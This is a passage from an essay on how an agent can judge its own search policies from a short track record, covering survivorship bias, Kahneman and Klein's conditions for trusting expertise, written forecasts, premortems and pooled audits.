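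So an agent's own record often grows too slowly to justify the policy that produced it. The wait is longer if the observer is skeptical. Someone who initially thinks only one policy in ten is careful needs over 30 searches on average. An agent that revises its policy every few searches may have to restart the count each time, because its old results came from a different policy.

The wait also depends on how different the policies are. If one succeeded 60 percent of the time and the other 5 percent, three or four searches would usually tell them apart. If they succeeded 12 and 10 percent of the time, it would take about 1,400. Those rates lie on either side of the 1/9 threshold, so the agent should search under one policy and not the other, but a wrong choice loses it only about 10 tasks.

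The agent can act on odds lower than 20 to 1. At even odds, its next search has a 20 percent chance of success, which is enough to make searching the better bet. But it then relies more on its starting odds and its estimate of how good the two policies are than on its record. Meta-induction gives it a reason to follow the method with the best record so far, even if that record is too short to show that the method is good.

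### Where experience can be trusted

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when people should trust the judgment of someone with long experience. The two psychologists had expected to disagree. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly, often without comparing options. Kahneman was better known for studying mistakes, including his own. As a young man in the Israeli army, he had assessed candidates for officer training, and he felt sure that he could predict how they would do even after statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were nearly worthless.

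They agreed on two main conditions. The environment has to be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the person needs prolonged practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses who care for newborns can meet both. Some could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. People who pick stocks or make long-term political forecasts don't meet the first condition, so practice doesn't help them much.

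By this standard, an agent has more reason to trust its experience with small improvements than with large ones. If each search took an hour, the agent could collect 22 results in 22 hours. A programmer who often writes short scripts to save time finds out within days which ones were worthwhile. A firm that sets its research budget once a year may wait years for the results and then be unable to separate them from the effects of other changes.

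Skill at small decisions may not carry over to large ones. Kahneman and Klein describe professionals who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgments but little clear feedback on their long-term ones, and who become overconfident about the latter. An agent that has usually been right about one-hour fixes could feel just as sure about a 100-hour search. That confidence is weak evidence that it is right, since people generally can't tell their sound intuitions from their faulty ones.

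Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he was infecting them. Similarly, an agent could make its predictions come true by working harder on the searches it expects to succeed.

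Lewis and Simmons (2020), in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, found that people are more motivated to improve their chances of success when those chances are already high. They suggest that outcome bias affects such choices even before the result is known. In the running example, this preference makes no sense, because raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 90 tasks on average, the same as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9.

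### The agents nobody hears from

An observer can collect results faster by looking at many agents, but those whose bets paid off are usually easier to find. Kahneman and Klein note that business books celebrate leaders who followed their instincts on major decisions, and that many of those successes owed more to luck than to genius. Drawing conclusions from the winners alone is called *survivorship bias*.

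Suppose 1,000 agents follow the careless policy, each runs one search, and about 100 succeed. If all of the successful agents publish their stories but only one in 20 of the others does, readers will find 100 successes and 45 failures. The policy will seem to succeed 69 percent of the time, although its real rate is 10 percent and the agents would have done better not to search. A hundred published successes could also have come from about 333 agents following the careful policy. A reader who doesn't know how many agents tried can't tell the two cases apart.

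An agent's own history has the same defect when failure would have destroyed the agent. Suppose a type of self-modification has a 10 percent chance of being fatal. After five such modifications, about 59 percent of agents are still running, and all of them have records with no failures. Similarly, an agent that climbs through level after level, as in nostalgebraist's parable, will remember no predators until it meets the first one.

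### An audit that begins before the result

An audit takes time too, so the agent should consider what it could gain from one. Suppose the agent with 1,000 hours thinks its policy is equally likely to be careful or careless, and it has one search to decide on. Without an audit it should search, and it can expect to complete 1,080 tasks. If it knew which policy it had, it would decline the search in the careless case and complete 1,000 tasks instead of 990. This would raise the average to 1,085, so even a perfect audit is worth only 5 tasks. For this agent, an audit that takes more than about 5 hours isn't worthwhile. An agent that faces many such decisions can justify a longer audit.

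The easiest part is to write down a forecast before investing anything, which the agent can do alone in perhaps an hour. It records its estimate of p, the hours it expects to use, what will count as success, and the best alternative it is giving up. Without a written forecast, it may later misremember what it expected. Baron and Hershey cite experiments from 1975 in which people who knew how a story ended overestimated how likely that ending would have seemed to someone who didn't know it.

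A group can add what Klein calls a premortem, in which members imagine that the plan has already failed, spend two minutes writing down why, and then share their reasons. People can think of more criticisms when they treat the failure as certain, and the exercise lets them raise doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves.

Next, someone should judge the decision from the notes alone. An agent that remembers the result can't easily do this itself, so a colleague, or a copy of the agent saved before the search ended, needs to spend an hour or so on it. In *Trust the process not the product* (2019), the Colorado Division of Probation Services similarly advises people who review its officers' cases to consider what the officer knew at the time before giving feedback. It also advises them to ask about different scenarios, in case the officer is using a rule only because it once worked in another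 situation.

The reviewer can check for consistency without waiting for results. Kahneman and Klein report that people often reach different conclusions when they see the same case twice. In a 1970 study, simple formulas imitated how individual clinicians weighed test scores. The formulas almost always diagnosed new cases more accurately than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the same weights every time. If an agent puts p at 0.05 one month and 0.3 the next, with no new information, at least one estimate is wrong. Re-estimating a few old proposals might take another hour or two.

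Scoring forecasts takes minutes once the results are in, but scores for whole searches build up as slowly as any other record. The agent can get results sooner by also forecasting milestones. Suppose it expects to meet 80 percent of them, while an observer suspects it will meet 50 percent. If the agent is right and the milestones are independent, it will take about 17 milestones on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of its figure. With a milestone every 10 hours, that takes less time than two full searches. However, milestones within a search are seldom fully independent, and an agent that predicts next week's progress well may still be bad at predicting whether the search will pay off.

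To judge how well the agent chooses, an auditor also has to know how the declined searches would have turned out. If 30 percent of the accepted searches succeed, but 30 percent of the declined ones would have succeeded too, the agent was right to search but chose among searches no better than chance. Running a declined search with a p of 0.05 to find out lowers the agent's expected total by 55 tasks, far more than an agent with one decision would gain from the audit. An agent with a long life could run one declined search in ten, chosen at random, lowering its expected total by an average of 5.5 tasks per declined search. It should then judge its choices by the whole sample, because a single missed success could lead it to condemn a good decision, as happened with the people who rated the gambles.

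Agents can share the work by pooling their records. Suppose 100 similar agents use the same policy, and the first 25 each spend an hour reporting their forecast and result. Those 25 hours provide about as many results as the earlier calculation called for. The other 75 agents could then gain up to 5 tasks each, or 375 together. To avoid survivorship bias, every agent has to register its search before starting, so that failures and agents that disappear are still counted. The searches also have to be reasonably independent. If all 25 agents look for the same method, they may all fail for the same reason, and their reports will contain little more evidence than one.

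No agent can create a pooled record alone, and the first 25 to report a search can't use the record when deciding whether to make that search. They have to rely on whatever estimate of p they can make themselves.
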